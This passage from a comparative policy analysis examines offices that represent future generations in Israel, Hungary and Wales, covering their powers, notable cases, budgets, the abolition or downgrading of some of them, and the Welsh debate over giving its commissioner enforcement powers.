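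The effect of a delay depended on when it came. If a committee took up an ordinary bill in June and the commissioner asked for three weeks, the majority could still pass it in July and would lose almost nothing.

Now suppose the bill belongs to a budget package and the Knesset has one week left to pass it. Shoham and Lamay explain that if the Knesset had not voted on the year's budget by March, it had to dissolve and hold an election. A three-week delay could then lead to an election in which many members lose their seats. The government can try to proceed without the commissioner's opinion, risk an election, or drop the measure he objects to. If the measure is small, dropping it would probably harm the government least.

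In general, a government should give way when the concession would hurt it less than the delay, after allowing for the chance that the commissioner is bluffing. Near a deadline, a delay would do so much damage that even a small chance of one may be enough to make the government concede. But this only works when the commissioner wants something the government can do without, and no government would have abandoned its whole budget to satisfy him.

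Shoham and Lamay describe one case in which the government wanted to postpone a law on integrating children with special needs into ordinary schools, to stay within its planned budget. Shoham argued in committee that postponement would save less than 1 per cent of the budget but cost society much more once the children grew up without the chance to take a full part in it. Outside the formal debate, with the vote on the 2003 budget a few days away, he told officials that he would demand time for a fuller opinion if he had to. The government dropped its plan to postpone the law.

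Shoham never had to carry out the threat. Rose and Hoffmann also count the case as a success and say he made the threat informally, but they list Shoham and Lamay's chapter among their sources, so their account is not independent confirmation. The open argument in committee may also have helped. Still, the timing and the small sum at stake make Shoham's explanation plausible.

Shoham used this power sparingly. Delaying the budget would have angered both the coalition and the opposition, since neither wanted the Knesset to dissolve. He wrote that he risked "drawing antagonism from all sides", according to the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017). Rose and Hoffmann add that a simple majority could amend the law that had created his office. The legislators whose bills he could delay could therefore abolish his office. Bargaining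 in private reduced that risk but left outsiders with little evidence of how often the threat of delay worked.

### What the office achieved

Shoham had up to four staff and a yearly budget of 2 million shekels, or about €400,000. According to Rose and Hoffmann, the office worked on 273 issues over five years and wrote 145 position papers. It launched 166 legislative initiatives, including amendments to existing laws, and 93 of them succeeded.

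These numbers are impressive for such a small office, but they do not show how much difference the office made. Rose and Hoffmann do not explain what counted as success, and some of the 93 may have passed without the office's help. They credit Shoham with a law on air pollution, legislation that followed a campaign against childhood obesity, and several initiatives to protect open land from building. The special-needs law is better evidence of his influence, because the government had taken the opposite position a few days earlier.

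Mistaken forecasts had left Israel's pension funds in deficit, so later generations would have to pay for the pensions of people already alive. Shoham joined the steering committee that drew up a new law on mandatory pensions. This gave him access, but it is unclear which parts of the law, if any, would have been different without him.

Several of the office's efforts concerned living children. In March 2002 Tamar Gozansky, who chaired the Knesset's committee on children's rights, asked Shoham to support a bill that would require every Knesset bill to specify its effect on children. He agreed, and when it became law he supervised how the Knesset applied it. Shoham and Lamay wrote that future generations began with "the next baby to be born tomorrow morning", but they also accepted a duty to living children. Rose and Hoffmann think this softened the apparent conflict between present and future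 people. The attention to living children also makes the office's record less informative about representing people not yet born, since even the special-needs case, its best-documented success, mainly helped children who could soon have voted.

The office had less success in securing lasting legal protection for future people. It initiated a bill to make sustainable development a constitutional principle through a Basic Law, one of the laws that serve Israel in place of a formal constitution. Only a majority of all Knesset members could have changed it. The coalition insisted on an ordinary law instead, and Shoham and Lamay were still negotiating the wording when they wrote their chapter.

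Technology was a small part of the office's work, although the explanatory notes mentioned it. The office supported a national council for civil research and development, and it wanted an academic expert on the committee that funded industrial research. Shoham and Lamay used sustainable development as their guide to what future people need, but found that it did not settle questions such as whether to allow human reproductive cloning. They concluded that the office had to consider each government activity separately. With four staff it could not do that for long, so it concentrated on laws that would make other bodies consider the future. When the Knesset debated a law to protect the coast, for instance, the office pressed for planners, marine biologists and environmental groups to join the ministries on the committee that would apply it.

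According to both accounts, the office needed better access to the government. Shoham and Lamay observed that many harmful laws begin with something a ministry has done or failed to do, long before a bill reaches the Knesset. The commissioner's right to delay did not apply at that stage, or to decisions ministers could make without the Knesset's approval.

### The empty post

Shoham took up the post just before the 2002 budget year, when the public was angry that the Knesset was spending more on itself while cutting welfare. The press called the new office a luxury, and Knesset members soon proposed one bill to reduce its powers and another to abolish it.

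Shoham and Lamay write that press coverage later won the office some respect, but few members attended meetings of the subcommittee that oversaw it. The Knesset House Committee's *Protocol No. 1* (2003) lists two members at the June 2003 meeting. Its *Protocol No. 2* (2004) and *Protocol No. 3* (2004) list only one member, the chair, Omri Sharon, at the February meeting and at the August meeting where Shoham presented his annual report.

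Sources date the end of the office to 2005 or 2006. It was still operating in 2005, when Shoham and Lamay described its activities in the present tense. Shoham's term ended in 2006 and nobody succeeded him. That October, Knesset member Avigdor Yitzhaki asked for an early debate on a bill to abolish the post (Knesset House Committee, *Protocol No. 45*, 2006). The post stayed in the law for another four years.

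Rose and Hoffmann say that leaving the commissioner's post empty violated the law. The law required a new appointment, but its timetable for replacing a commissioner at the end of a term applied only "if at all possible", and there was no penalty for missing it. The Knesset could therefore end the commissioner's work without voting to do so.

In November 2010 the House Committee considered another bill to abolish the post, by Moshe Gafni and the committee's chair, Yariv Levin. Shoham attended as the former commissioner, according to the Knesset House Committee's *Protocol No. 127* (2010). An amendment that year removed the post from the law.

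The usual explanation comes from a 2013 report by Naama Teschner of the Knesset's research centre, quoted by the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development. Teschner wrote that members objected to the office's cost and felt that it had "too much authority to interfere in their work". One member complained that the office had failed to separate providing facts from "determining morally what is good and what is bad", and had deprived elected members of their role.

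Cost is the less convincing reason, since Rose and Hoffmann describe the office's budget as very modest. They conclude that the office's strength led to its closure. That fits the resentment Teschner reports, but Shoham rarely used his strongest power, and the member's complaint was about moral judgements, which Shoham could have offered without any power to delay bills. A weaker commissioner might have annoyed the Knesset less, though probably not enough to satisfy that member. It can't have helped that no organisation had campaigned to create the office, so none had much reason to fight for its survival.

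Knesset members have since tried to revive the commission. The Knesset's *Future Generations Commission Bill* (2021) lists two earlier attempts, but none has succeeded. The 2021 version returned to much of Lapid's original draft, with a single seven-year term and a right to demand information from any minister, but it did not include a right to time for preparing an opinion.

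## Hungary: an ombudsman who could investigate and go to court

Hungary's Parliament created an ombudsman for future generations in 2007, a year after the Israeli commissioner's post became vacant. An ombudsman investigates complaints about public bodies, usually without the power to overrule them. Sándor Fülöp, a lawyer who held the new office from May 2008 until the end of 2011, could also demand information from companies, suspend some official decisions and take cases to court. A new constitution then reduced the post to that of a deputy ombudsman and removed most of those powers.

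Unlike the Israeli office, this one had campaigners behind it. In 2000 the environmental group Védegylet ("Protect the Future") proposed it in a bill drafted by László Sólyom, the first president of Hungary's Constitutional Court. *An Institution for a Sustainable Future* (Debisso and Szabó, 2021) describes how the group set up a "shadow" ombudsman, which took up environmental cases under the bill's procedures while politicians ignored or rejected the bill. By 2007 Sólyom was President of Hungary, and all five parties in Parliament supported the idea. He nominated Fülöp, and Parliament elected him to a six-year term by a two-thirds majority.

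### A right that already existed

The office was named for future generations, but its powers rested on everyone's constitutional right to a healthy environment. In 1994 the Constitutional Court had ruled that the state may not reduce the environmental protection its laws already provide unless another fundamental right or constitutional principle makes this unavoidable, and that any such reduction must be proportionate. Hungarian lawyers call this rule non-derogation.

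The rule let Fülöp judge a change in the law without guessing what future people will want. He could compare protection before and after the change and ask the government to justify any loss. For example, when the government relaxed noise limits because festival organisers found them too burdensome, he asked the Constitutional Court to annul the new rules.

Non-derogation is less useful for a new technology, because there may be no earlier level of protection to defend. When Fülöp's office criticised the European Union's rules on genetically modified crops, it had to argue instead that the risk assessments were inadequate.

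### From complaint to court

The office began work in December 2008 with 35 staff. According to its first report, the *Comprehensive Summary of the Report of the Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations* (2010), it had dealt with 422 complaints by the end of 2009. It opened 271 investigations and completed 97. It issued formal statements in 37 cases and found breaches in 26. It also took part in 81 consultations on proposed laws.

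Anyone could complain, though normally only after trying the ordinary administrative appeals, and not once the matter was in court. A typical case went as follows:

1. Lawyers and environmental experts examined the complaint together. In major cases they visited the site and questioned residents.
2. They sent a draft of their findings to everyone involved and revised it in the light of the replies.
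3. If Fülöp found a breach, he recommended a remedy. The recipient had to answer by a deadline but did not have to comply.
4. If the answer was inadequate, he could ask a court to suspend the harmful activity. He could also join a lawsuit or start one.

Fülöp could suspend an administrative decision himself if it directly endangered the right to a healthy environment. Rose found no other proxy with such extensive rights to go to court. But officials did not always accept this authority. When Fülöp asked the state's property council to suspend a reorganisation of regional waterworks while he investigated, he met objections that the matter was outside his competence.

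Fülöp also had more access to information than the Israeli commissioner. Rose notes that he could obtain business secrets from private companies, provided he kept them confidential. Byrne's committee offered Anthropic the same condition. But when Fülöp repeatedly asked the minister in charge of the Prime Minister's Office for papers on how the government was spending its income from selling emission rights, the minister never provided them, which broke the law on ombudsmen.

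Fülöp seldom needed to go to court. By the time of his first report, he had joined three administrative cases and one civil case, and had started one action of his own. By his own estimate, authorities accepted his arguments and changed their decisions in roughly half of the individual cases, but this figure doesn't distinguish a small correction from the cancellation of a large project.

### A radar station and a power plant

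The Ministry of Defence wanted to build a military radar station on Tubes, a hill near Pécs, a city of 160,000 people. Protests and litigation had gone on for several years. Fülöp investigated and found that the site lay inside the protective zone around the city's drinking water source and that the plan broke many of the zone's requirements. The Budapest Metropolitan Court nevertheless held that a special law exempting military projects from building rules also overrode the rules protecting water.

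Fülöp asked the Supreme Court for an extraordinary review of that judgment. The court accepted his claim and annulled the building licence. The ministry could have applied for another, but the defence minister announced that the radar would not be built on Tubes.

This is the clearest success of Fülöp's time in office. The protesters had kept the dispute going, but an appeal against the licence had already failed, so the licence would probably have stood if he had not gone to the Supreme Court. Israel's commissioner could not have taken up the case, because defence was outside his remit.

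The other case concerned a large straw-burning power plant planned for Szerencs, in the Tokaj wine region, a World Heritage site. Fülöp concluded that the plant conflicted with the site's management plan. The municipality had not carried out the environmental assessment that should have come before its land-use plan. The environmental inspectorate had not examined whether the plant would use energy efficiently or could supply heat as well as electricity. He called on the authorities to re-examine the plans.

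No court ruled against the plant. *Protecting the Interests of Future Generations* (Anderson, 2018) reports, citing an interview with Fülöp, that the developers appear to have dropped the project. Fülöp's findings gave opponents strong arguments and would have slowed approval, but the developers may also have had commercial reasons. The evidence for his influence is much weaker here than in the radar case.

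### Complaints from the living

Only living people could complain, and most complained about immediate problems near their homes. Noise and local building plans accounted for much of the caseload. Anderson therefore doubts that an ombudsman is the right model. Future people cannot report a grievance, and their interests probably require new policies more than better enforcement of existing ones.

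Fülöp's report answers that protecting the environment of people alive now largely overlaps with representing those who come later. This is plainly true of a city's groundwater, and it seems to be how such offices worked in practice. Fodor (2013), in *Institutional representation of future generations*, interviewed representatives of four such offices, including those of Hungary, Israel and New Zealand, and found that none had defined future generations precisely. They mainly protected the natural systems that living people depend on, so that those systems would last.

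The overlap is smaller for slow harms that no neighbour has noticed yet. Fülöp tried to address these through research and advice. His office calculated how much greenhouse gas Hungary could emit between 2000 and 2049 and urged the government to stop subsidising heavily polluting businesses. The government ignored most of his recommendations on the state budget. He had much more success when someone brought a complaint and a specific law applied to it. An office that relies on complaints will hear little about a danger until somebody has felt its effects, which may be too late if the harm is irreversible.

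### From ombudsman to deputy

The Fidesz party won the 2010 election overwhelmingly and rewrote the constitution the following year. The new constitution, the Fundamental Law, took effect on 1 January 2012. The government merged three of Hungary's four ombudsman offices under a single Commissioner for Fundamental Rights. Less than four years into his six-year term, Fülöp became one of the commissioner's two deputies. His staff fell from 35 to four. A few years later the deputy had a staff of nine and help from the commissioner's environment department.

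| Power | Ombudsman, 2008–2011 | Deputy, since 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| To speak | Made recommendations, commented on bills and could address Parliament | Issues statements and speaks to parliamentary committees; comments on draft laws through the commissioner |
| To see documents | Could demand them from public bodies and companies, including business secrets | Takes part in investigations that the commissioner conducts |
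| To demand reasons | Recipients of critical findings had to reply by a deadline | Only the commissioner owes the deputy reasons, for refusing to open an investigation or go to the Constitutional Court |
| To delay | Could suspend some administrative decisions | No power to do so independently |
| To sue | Could join or start lawsuits and petition the Constitutional Court | Can ask the commissioner to petition the Constitutional Court, and can send it opinions |
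| To appoint | None | None |

The President nominated Fülöp, but Parliament now elects the deputy on the commissioner's recommendation. The deputy therefore owes his job partly to the commissioner, whose consent he needs to use his strongest powers.

Debisso and Szabó defend the new arrangement. They point out that the deputy's mandate now covers the interests of future generations in general, which could include education or public debt as well as the environment. They report that, up to 2021, the commissioner had never refused an investigation the deputy proposed. Marcel Szabó was the deputy for several years, so he knew the arrangement well but had a stake in defending it. The lack of refusals is also hard to interpret, because a deputy may not propose investigations that the commissioner is likely to refuse.

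Anderson is more critical, reporting that observers widely saw the deputy as less politically independent. He also worries about the breadth of the mandate. As deputy, Szabó took up the use of human embryos and fetal tissue to test and make food and cosmetics. Anderson warns that someone could use the interests of future generations to argue for restricting abortion or for building more roads. Fülöp also had discretion, but the right to a healthy environment limited it more.

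### The deputy and the Constitutional Court

Much of the deputy's work has consisted of warnings and proposals. In 2015 he called for protecting one of the last habitats of a mole-rat species with about 400 animals left, and the local national park directorate then proposed making the habitat a nature reserve. In 2016 he proposed planting a tree for every newborn. Parliament rejected the idea, but in 2020 the government promised ten trees per baby. The Commissioner for Fundamental Rights of Hungary's *Public Notions and Documents* lists more recent work, including a 2022 proposal to recognize the value of ecosystems in law and a 2024 opinion on the deposit scheme for bottles and cans.

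The most important results came from the Constitutional Court. Article P of the Fundamental Law obliges the state and everyone else to preserve natural resources and cultural assets for future generations. Debisso and Szabó describe several cases in which the court considered this duty:

- In 2015 the court struck down parts of an Act that would have let other government bodies take over conservation land from the national park directorates. The deputy had argued that this would be unconstitutional, and the court cited his statement.
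- In 2017 members of Parliament challenged the sale of land in Natura 2000, the EU's network of protected sites. The court asked for the deputy's opinion for the first time, and held that the core duty to protect biodiversity allows no exceptions.
- In 2018 the President challenged an Act on groundwater, and the court again asked for the deputy's opinion.
- In 2020 the court found several parts of a 2017 forestry law unconstitutional because they favoured forest owners over the environment. The deputy had opposed the bill in parliamentary committees. After it passed, he asked the commissioner to challenge it.

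These rulings reach further than Fülöp's victory over the radar station, which stopped a single project, because they limit what Parliament may do. The deputy's share of the credit is harder to judge, since others brought the 2017 and 2018 cases and might have won without him. His influence is clearest in the forestry case, but even there he needed the commissioner's agreement, and the ruling came about three years after Parliament passed the law.

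The post survived until at least December 2024, when Gyula Bándi, then the deputy, attended a parliamentary committee's review of the office's work (Commissioner for Fundamental Rights of Hungary, *The National Assembly's Committee on Sustainable Development Discussed the 2023 Activity Report*, 2024). Fidesz has since lost power, and it is unclear what the new government, led by the Tisza party, intends to do with the post.

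### Retaliation or reorganisation

One explanation for the downgrade is that the government was punishing the office for becoming too effective. Fülöp had made enemies by defeating the Ministry of Defence in court and criticising the state budget, and he admitted in his report to "a cold relationship" with some ministries.

The timing counts against this explanation. Most of the disputes in his first report date from 2008 and 2009, before Fidesz came to power, so he had mainly obstructed its opponents. Fidesz was also one of the five parties that had agreed to create the office. The merger also affected the ombudsmen for civil rights and for minorities, so it would have been an indirect way to punish one environmental lawyer.

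A general reorganisation therefore explains the merger better, but the motive was not necessarily harmless. Anderson sees the office's short life as a possible symptom of growing authoritarianism, and a government that wants fewer independent critics can combine their offices. The merger also did not require such a large loss of power. The new law could have moved Fülöp into the same office as the others and still let him investigate and sue on his own authority. Dislike of a strong ombudsman may explain why it did not, though there is no direct evidence.

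### What the constitution protected

Before 2012 the constitution guaranteed the right to a healthy environment, but the ombudsman's office and powers came from an ordinary Act. The Fundamental Law names the deputy and tasks him with protecting the interests of future generations. Rose uses him as an example of a proxy with constitutional protection. Although the deputy's office is weaker than the earlier one, its legal basis is firmer because an ordinary majority cannot simply abolish it or let the law lapse. The constitution does not, however, guarantee the deputy a particular number of staff or the right to sue.

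Constitutional protection preserved the principle of non-derogation better than it preserved the ombudsman's office. The Constitutional Court has continued to apply its 1994 non-derogation rule under the Fundamental Law, and Article P gave it further grounds to do so. Members of Parliament, the President and the commissioner have all been able to bring cases, so invoking the rule did not depend on a strong ombudsman. In 2015 the court held that changing the institutions that protect nature can itself reduce the level of protection. The cut in the ombudsman's staff from 35 to four looks like such a change, but a challenge would have been very difficult because the Fundamental Law itself had demoted the ombudsman.

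None of this protects an office from a party that can rewrite the constitution, as Fidesz did. The new majority may be able to do the same. In August 2026, Parliament elected the head of a new anti-corruption agency by 137 votes to 7 (Euractiv, 2026, *Le Parlement hongrois élit une responsable en charge de la lutte*). Amending the Fundamental Law takes 133 votes, two thirds of the 199 members. If the same 137 members agreed, they could give the ombudsman for future generations his old powers back or abolish the post.

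## Wales: a commissioner who advises and reviews

The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales gives advice, reports on progress and reviews how public bodies work. The commissioner cannot delay a bill, as Israel's commissioner could, or take a public body to court, as Hungary's ombudsman could. The office opened in 2016, so it has lasted twice as long as Israel's, and nearly three times as long as Hungary's did with its original powers.

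The *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015* created the Welsh commissioner, though most of the Act concerns other public bodies. Israel and Hungary each set up one office to urge everyone else to consider the interests of future people. The Welsh parliament, now called the Senedd, instead gave public bodies themselves the duty to consider those interests and created a small office to help them do so.

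### A duty on public bodies

By 2026 the duty covered about 55 bodies. They include the Welsh ministers, every council and health board, the fire authorities, the national parks and the National Library, according to Senedd Research's *The Well-being of Future Generations Act*. Each body sets its own objectives, takes steps to meet them and reports on the results.

The objectives must contribute as much as possible to seven national goals: a Wales that is prosperous, resilient, healthier, more equal and globally responsible, with cohesive communities and a vibrant culture in which the Welsh language thrives. Each body must also meet present needs without compromising the ability of future generations to meet theirs. The Act divides this principle into five "ways of working":

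- Long term: balancing short-term needs against the need to safeguard long-term ones.
- Prevention: acting to stop problems from occurring or getting worse.
- Integration: considering how one objective affects the seven goals, the body's other objectives and those of other public bodies.
- Collaboration: working with anyone who could help the body meet its objectives.
- Involvement: bringing in people with an interest in the goals, who should reflect the diversity of the area.

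A council that wants to close a village school, for example, should involve the families and consider how closure would affect the community and the Welsh language in twenty years' time, but it can still close the school after doing so.

Private companies and charities have no duties under the Act. Some have adopted it voluntarily, including the Football Association of Wales and the Principality Building Society, according to witnesses who gave evidence for *Fit for the Future?* (2026), the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee's review of the Act's first ten years.

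### Advice and reviews

Welsh ministers appoint the commissioner for seven years. Sophie Howe was the first commissioner, and Derek Walker succeeded her in 2023. Walker's deputy, Marie Brousseau-Navarro, described three kinds of Welsh commissioner to the Senedd committee. A regulator, such as the Welsh Language Commissioner, can set and enforce legal standards. A champion, such as the Children's Commissioner, defends the rights of a particular group. The Future Generations Commissioner is a promoter, who encourages and advises. Walker called this the weakest of the three kinds.

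Much of the advice concerns the details of policy. In February 2026, the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales (2026) wrote to Rebecca Evans, the minister responsible for energy, arguing that the Act's principles should shape the whole of a planned energy deal. The commissioner also criticised the deal's accelerated timetable and discussed the terms on which local people could own or benefit from projects. Evans did not have to follow this advice.

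A review under Section 20 of the Act gives the commissioner more leverage. The commissioner examines whether a public body takes account of the long-term impact of what it does, and so how far it is safeguarding future generations' ability to meet their needs. The body must take part and supply evidence. It must then take all reasonable steps to follow the commissioner's recommendations, unless it has a good reason not to or chooses a different course. Either way, it must publish its response.

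This duty to respond is fairly demanding on paper. But the body itself judges whether its reasons are good enough, and the commissioner cannot overrule it. Walker told the committee that a review was "not a strong power", though it was the strongest he had.

The commissioner has three of the six powers: he can speak, see documents during a review, and demand reasons afterwards. He can't overturn or postpone a decision, and he has no right to intervene when a council or a minister decides a planning application.

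### How the government replies

Rose counted a duty to respond as hard power, but the Welsh Government's replies to the commissioner show that a written answer may commit the government to little.

Walker's *Future Generations Report 2025* made 50 recommendations, 46 of them to the government. The Welsh Government (2026) answered each of the 46 and gave its reasons, although the report was not a Section 20 review. The Senedd committee thought five of the recommendations were especially important.

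| Recommendation | Reply | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Review the Act, with a public dialogue | "Considering positively for the future" | The government would wait for the committee's findings and its own costings |
| Simplify the partnerships between public bodies | Accepted in principle | Further reviews would determine whether the government fully accepted it |
| Reserve a growing share of funding for prevention | Rejected | It would limit institutions' control of their budgets, and prevention is hard to separate fairly from other spending |
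| Set budgets earlier and for several years at a time | Accepted in principle | The timing of UK budgets and elections leaves limited room |
| Have public bodies map their spending on prevention, using an agreed definition | Accepted in principle | A single method might not suit every service |

The refusal is the most useful of the five replies because it gives a reason that others can dispute. The committee did so, asking the next government to reconsider the rejection of a similar recommendation from the Auditor General, who had suggested several ways to encourage prevention other than reserving money for it. "Accepted in principle" is harder to dispute because the government agrees without saying when, or sometimes whether, it will act.

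A reply also lasts only as long as the government that gave it. After the May 2026 election, the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales planned to ask the new government for an updated response by 1 November, according to the commissioner's *Cymru Can The Long View* (2026).

### The road and the reviews

The decision people most often associate with the Act is the cancellation of the M4 relief road, a planned motorway around Newport that would have crossed the wetlands of the Gwent Levels. Howe publicly opposed the road. The public inquiry's inspector recommended building it, but the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected it in June 2019, citing its cost and the environmental damage.

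The Act probably strengthened the case against the road and gave Howe a recognised position from which to argue it. But the inspector and the First Minister worked under the same Act and came to opposite conclusions, so the Act alone can't have decided the outcome. A government with other uses for the money might have cancelled the road without it.

Transport policy later moved further in the same direction. In February 2023 the Welsh Government dropped or reconsidered most of the road schemes that an independent panel had examined, and it adopted stricter tests for new roads. The Act's supporters would hope for this kind of lasting policy change, which matters more than one cancelled motorway. However, Wales also had legal emissions targets and a tight budget, either of which could have led ministers to build fewer roads.

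By March 2026 commissioners had completed only two Section 20 reviews, both of them Howe's. In the first, Howe examined how nine public bodies spent £6.3 billion a year. According to the news site Wales 247, she concluded that spending on buildings, goods and services often did not serve future generations, and that the government was failing to give clear leadership on spending. A law on socially responsible procurement followed in 2023, but ministers were already working on it when the review came out.

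Howe's second review examined the Welsh Government's own use of the Act. It began on 31 January 2022 and drew on more than 40 evidence sessions with ministers, civil servants and others, according to the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Section 20 Review 2022*. Howe had no power over budgets or appointments, but the review obliged the government to explain its own workings. The Institute of Welsh Affairs, a think tank, told the Senedd committee that reviews took a lot of resources and that it was unclear whether they had led to any change.

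Howe said that the threat of a review had sometimes been enough to produce action. Shoham made a similar claim about delaying bills in Israel, and in both cases the evidence comes from the person who made the threats. Howe's claim is less persuasive, because a review only takes up some of a public body's time and embarrasses it.

The office itself points to smaller changes. All 13 of Wales's public services boards, which bring together the council, health board, fire authority and environmental regulator in each area, are now working on climate risk assessments, up from about half before the 2025 report. This is better evidence than most because it compares before and after, though other pressures may have contributed. Fifteen councils also accept that they need a plan to secure local food supplies in a crisis. That is only a start, and the office was helping three of them to write one.

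### Proving that the Act made the difference

Howe and several other witnesses acknowledged to the Senedd committee that it is hard to show that a decision resulted from the Act. The Act applies to nearly the whole Welsh public sector, which leaves few similar bodies outside it for comparison. Brexit, the pandemic and the rise in living costs all disrupted the same ten years. Officials also have an incentive to explain a decision in the language of the Act, whatever led them to make it.

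The Institute of Welsh Affairs calls the worst form of this "future-generations washing", in which a body adopts the Act's vocabulary but continues to act against its aims. Peter Davies, a former sustainable development commissioner, described a milder form, in which some public bodies comply with the Act through a separate process instead of building their plans around it. They can therefore complete the paperwork without changing their decisions.

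The reporting system makes the problem worse. Wales has national indicators to measure progress towards the seven goals, but public bodies don't have to take them into account when they monitor their own work. They choose their own objectives, some for less than five years and others for more than ten. Walker told the committee that this piecemeal approach made it impossible to assess progress towards those objectives, and he wanted the government to impose a common framework for each sector.

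The government brought in a research fellow, Adrian Kay, to work out how to evaluate the Act, and then considered options and costs. It would not commit its successor to carrying out an evaluation. Walker said he would have expected much closer involvement in the work. So after ten years Wales still lacked a full evaluation of the Act, and any later one will have to reconstruct what public bodies were doing before 2015.

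### The verdict after ten years

Audit Wales, which audits most public spending in the country, published *No Time to Lose* in April 2025. The report drew on five years of work on housing, health and social care, the climate and nature, and the ordinary running of public bodies. The Auditor General, Adrian Crompton, found that the Act was changing conversations, influencing longer-term planning and affecting some daily decisions. But some public bodies had given it little or no explicit consideration, and it was "not driving the system-wide change that was intended". He said the health service in particular had some way to go.

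Crompton's staff can examine only whether public bodies follow the sustainable development principle when they set objectives and take steps towards them. His findings are therefore strongest on planning and give less evidence of whether people's lives have improved. He asked for a wider remit to examine how public bodies are meeting the Act as a whole. He has not assessed whether the Act gives value for money, which he thought would be difficult if not impossible.

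The Senedd committee reached a similar verdict in March 2026. It found some good practice, but concluded that the rhetoric around the Act had too often failed to match what people saw in their communities. Nearly 350 members of the public took part in its discussions. Few of them knew much about the Act, though they liked its aims once someone had explained them. The Act makes involvement one of its five ways of working, but many participants felt that public bodies ignored their views and held consultations for show.

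Some obstacles are mundane. Public services boards cannot hold money or employ staff, and other partnerships with much the same members have formed alongside them. The committee called the result an "alphabet soup" and was frustrated that little had changed since an earlier committee complained about it in 2021. Walker said Wales was not on track to achieve the seven goals.

### Money and independence

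The economist Calvin Jones told the committee that the commissioner's office received £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector of almost £30 billion. That is about 5 pence for every £1,000. An adviser doesn't need a budget proportional to the spending it advises on, and most witnesses thought the office was good value. But the office has too little money to examine more than a few of the 55 bodies closely, so most can expect to go years without a review.

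Reviews became harder to pay for after a change in accounting rules. The office used to save money in some years to spend on reviews in others. Walker told the Senedd committee that under the new rules he could no longer hold reserves. The whole cost of a review must now come from a single year's budget, unless ministers provide more money.

Ministers also control that budget, although the Welsh Government is the most important body the commissioner reviews. The committee warned that this control could threaten the office's independence and make commissioners less candid, though it did not accuse ministers of using money to influence the commissioner. A commissioner who wants to investigate the government depends on ministers to fund the work, and so has an obvious reason to avoid annoying them.

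The committee called the situation "unacceptable" and asked for an urgent solution to the reserves problem before the Senedd dissolved in April 2026. In the longer term, it wanted the Senedd to appoint and fund the commissioner directly, with the necessary law in place by early 2029, in time for the next commissioner. This would make the commissioner somewhat more independent of ministers, but it wouldn't guarantee the office's future. Israel's commissioner was part of the parliament that appointed him, and that parliament let his post fall empty.

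### Whether the Act needs teeth

Nobody has successfully used the Act to overturn a decision in court. The commissioner, quoted in the Caerphilly Observer, understood that judges had refused permission for all of the "very few" attempts to rely on it in judicial review, the procedure for challenging whether a public decision is lawful. In the best-known attempt, in 2019, a High Court judge refused to let opponents of a school closure at Cymer, in south Wales, rely on the Act. The judge treated the well-being duty as a broad aim to benefit the public as a whole, which individuals could not enforce.

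Some parts of the Act may be easier to enforce. Caer Smyth, a legal scholar at Cardiff University, told the committee that public bodies have clear duties to take account of the five ways of working and of ministers' guidance. Courts have long enforced similar duties in environmental law. A judge could quash a council's decision if the council had not considered the long term at all, but the council could then consider it and make the same decision again.

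Many organisations told the committee that the Act lacked effective enforcement. The Welsh Local Government Association, whose members would be subject to any stronger powers, complained that the Act has no obvious way to test whether a policy advances the goals and no consequences if it does not. Wales Environment Link, a network of environmental groups, thought that advice and guidance had been right for the first few years but that it was time to move beyond them.

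Health bodies and at least one council, however, feared that stricter enforcement would replace co-operation with box-ticking. Jane Davidson, the former minister who first proposed the Act, thinks of it as a constitutional framework and opposes penalties, though she would like more Section 20 reviews. Jane Hutt, then the minister responsible, said that not giving people rights they could enforce against public bodies was an "intentional policy choice".

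The researchers Suzanna Nesom and Eleanor MacKillop warned the committee about Israel, where they thought the commissioner's considerable powers had led to the end of the post. The warning is reasonable but applies mainly to a power to delay bills, which antagonises the legislators who can abolish the office. A Welsh commissioner with a right to sue would mostly use it against councils and health boards, which cannot vote to abolish the office, though suing ministers would be riskier.

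The committee found opinion fairly evenly split and chose a middle course. It recommended that the next government consider letting the commissioner start legal challenges to decisions that conflict with the Act's principles and goals. It rejected stronger models because they might damage the commissioner's relationship with public bodies.

Letting the commissioner bring court challenges might achieve little by itself. The Cymer challenge failed because the duty was too general, and a commissioner would be asking the court to enforce the same words. Howe made a narrower proposal that looks more workable. The commissioner could formally follow up a Section 20 review and apply to a court if a body failed to comply with the review's requirements. The judge could then compare a specific recommendation with the body's response, and would not have to decide what makes Wales "resilient".

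### The case for more time

Defenders of the Act reply that ten years is too soon to judge it. The Co-production Network for Wales, which promotes public involvement in services, told the Senedd committee that the country was still in the early stages. Hutt said that the founders of the Act had planned a 20-year programme to change behaviour and culture. She added that no government anywhere had yet made sustainable development part of every area of policy.

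This is a fair defence of the slower goals. Preventing chronic disease or restoring a river can take decades, so it would be odd to expect an Act about future generations to show most of its results in ten years. The National Infrastructure Commission for Wales also reported a real shift in government culture, with new teams and procedures giving long-term thinking more prominence.

But the argument for patience does not apply to everything the auditors found. A health board may need twenty years to make people healthier, but it could have started taking explicit account of the Act in its first year. The argument would also be stronger if the government had said what results it expected by the tenth or fifteenth year. Without such a timetable, supporters can still ask for more time in 2035. The committee asked the new government for a rapid review, with draft findings by June 2027 and any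 changes in force before the next Senedd election in 2030.

In May 2026, Walker asked elected politicians for help, calling for the Senedd to set up its own committee for the future (Gregory, 2026, *New Welsh Government urged to focus on long-term action over quick wins*).

### Data centres

Walker's most prominent intervention on AI concerns data centres, the buildings that house its computers. In May 2026 the queue to connect to the UK's electricity grid included about 173 requests from new data centres, according to Senedd Research's *Data centres in Wales*. The requests totalled more than 100 gigawatts, around twice the UK's peak demand. Many of these data centres will never be built, and the energy regulator, Ofgem, has said there are too many in the queue. Data centres also need water, particularly those that use liquid to cool densely packed AI chips.

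The previous Welsh Government had no detailed plan for data centres' extra demand for water. When a member of the Senedd asked in January 2026 how it was preparing, the minister answered that a new Strategic AI Advisory Group would improve its understanding of AI's environmental effects, and that officials were discussing cooling with the operators. The minister gave no figure for how much water the centres might use (Senedd, *WQ98006*, 2026).

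Walker used his strongest power in July 2026, when he announced Project Ynni, named after the Welsh word for energy. *Wales Must Act Now on Energy for People and Planet* (Business News Wales, 2026) describes it as a Section 20 review of how ministers and public bodies plan and deliver energy policy and infrastructure. It is the third such review and Walker's first. It aims to speed up the move to renewable energy and bring more benefit to communities. If it considers future demand for electricity, it would almost certainly have to consider data centres. Ministers will have to respond to his recommendations, but private developers will not, because the Act lets him review only public bodies.

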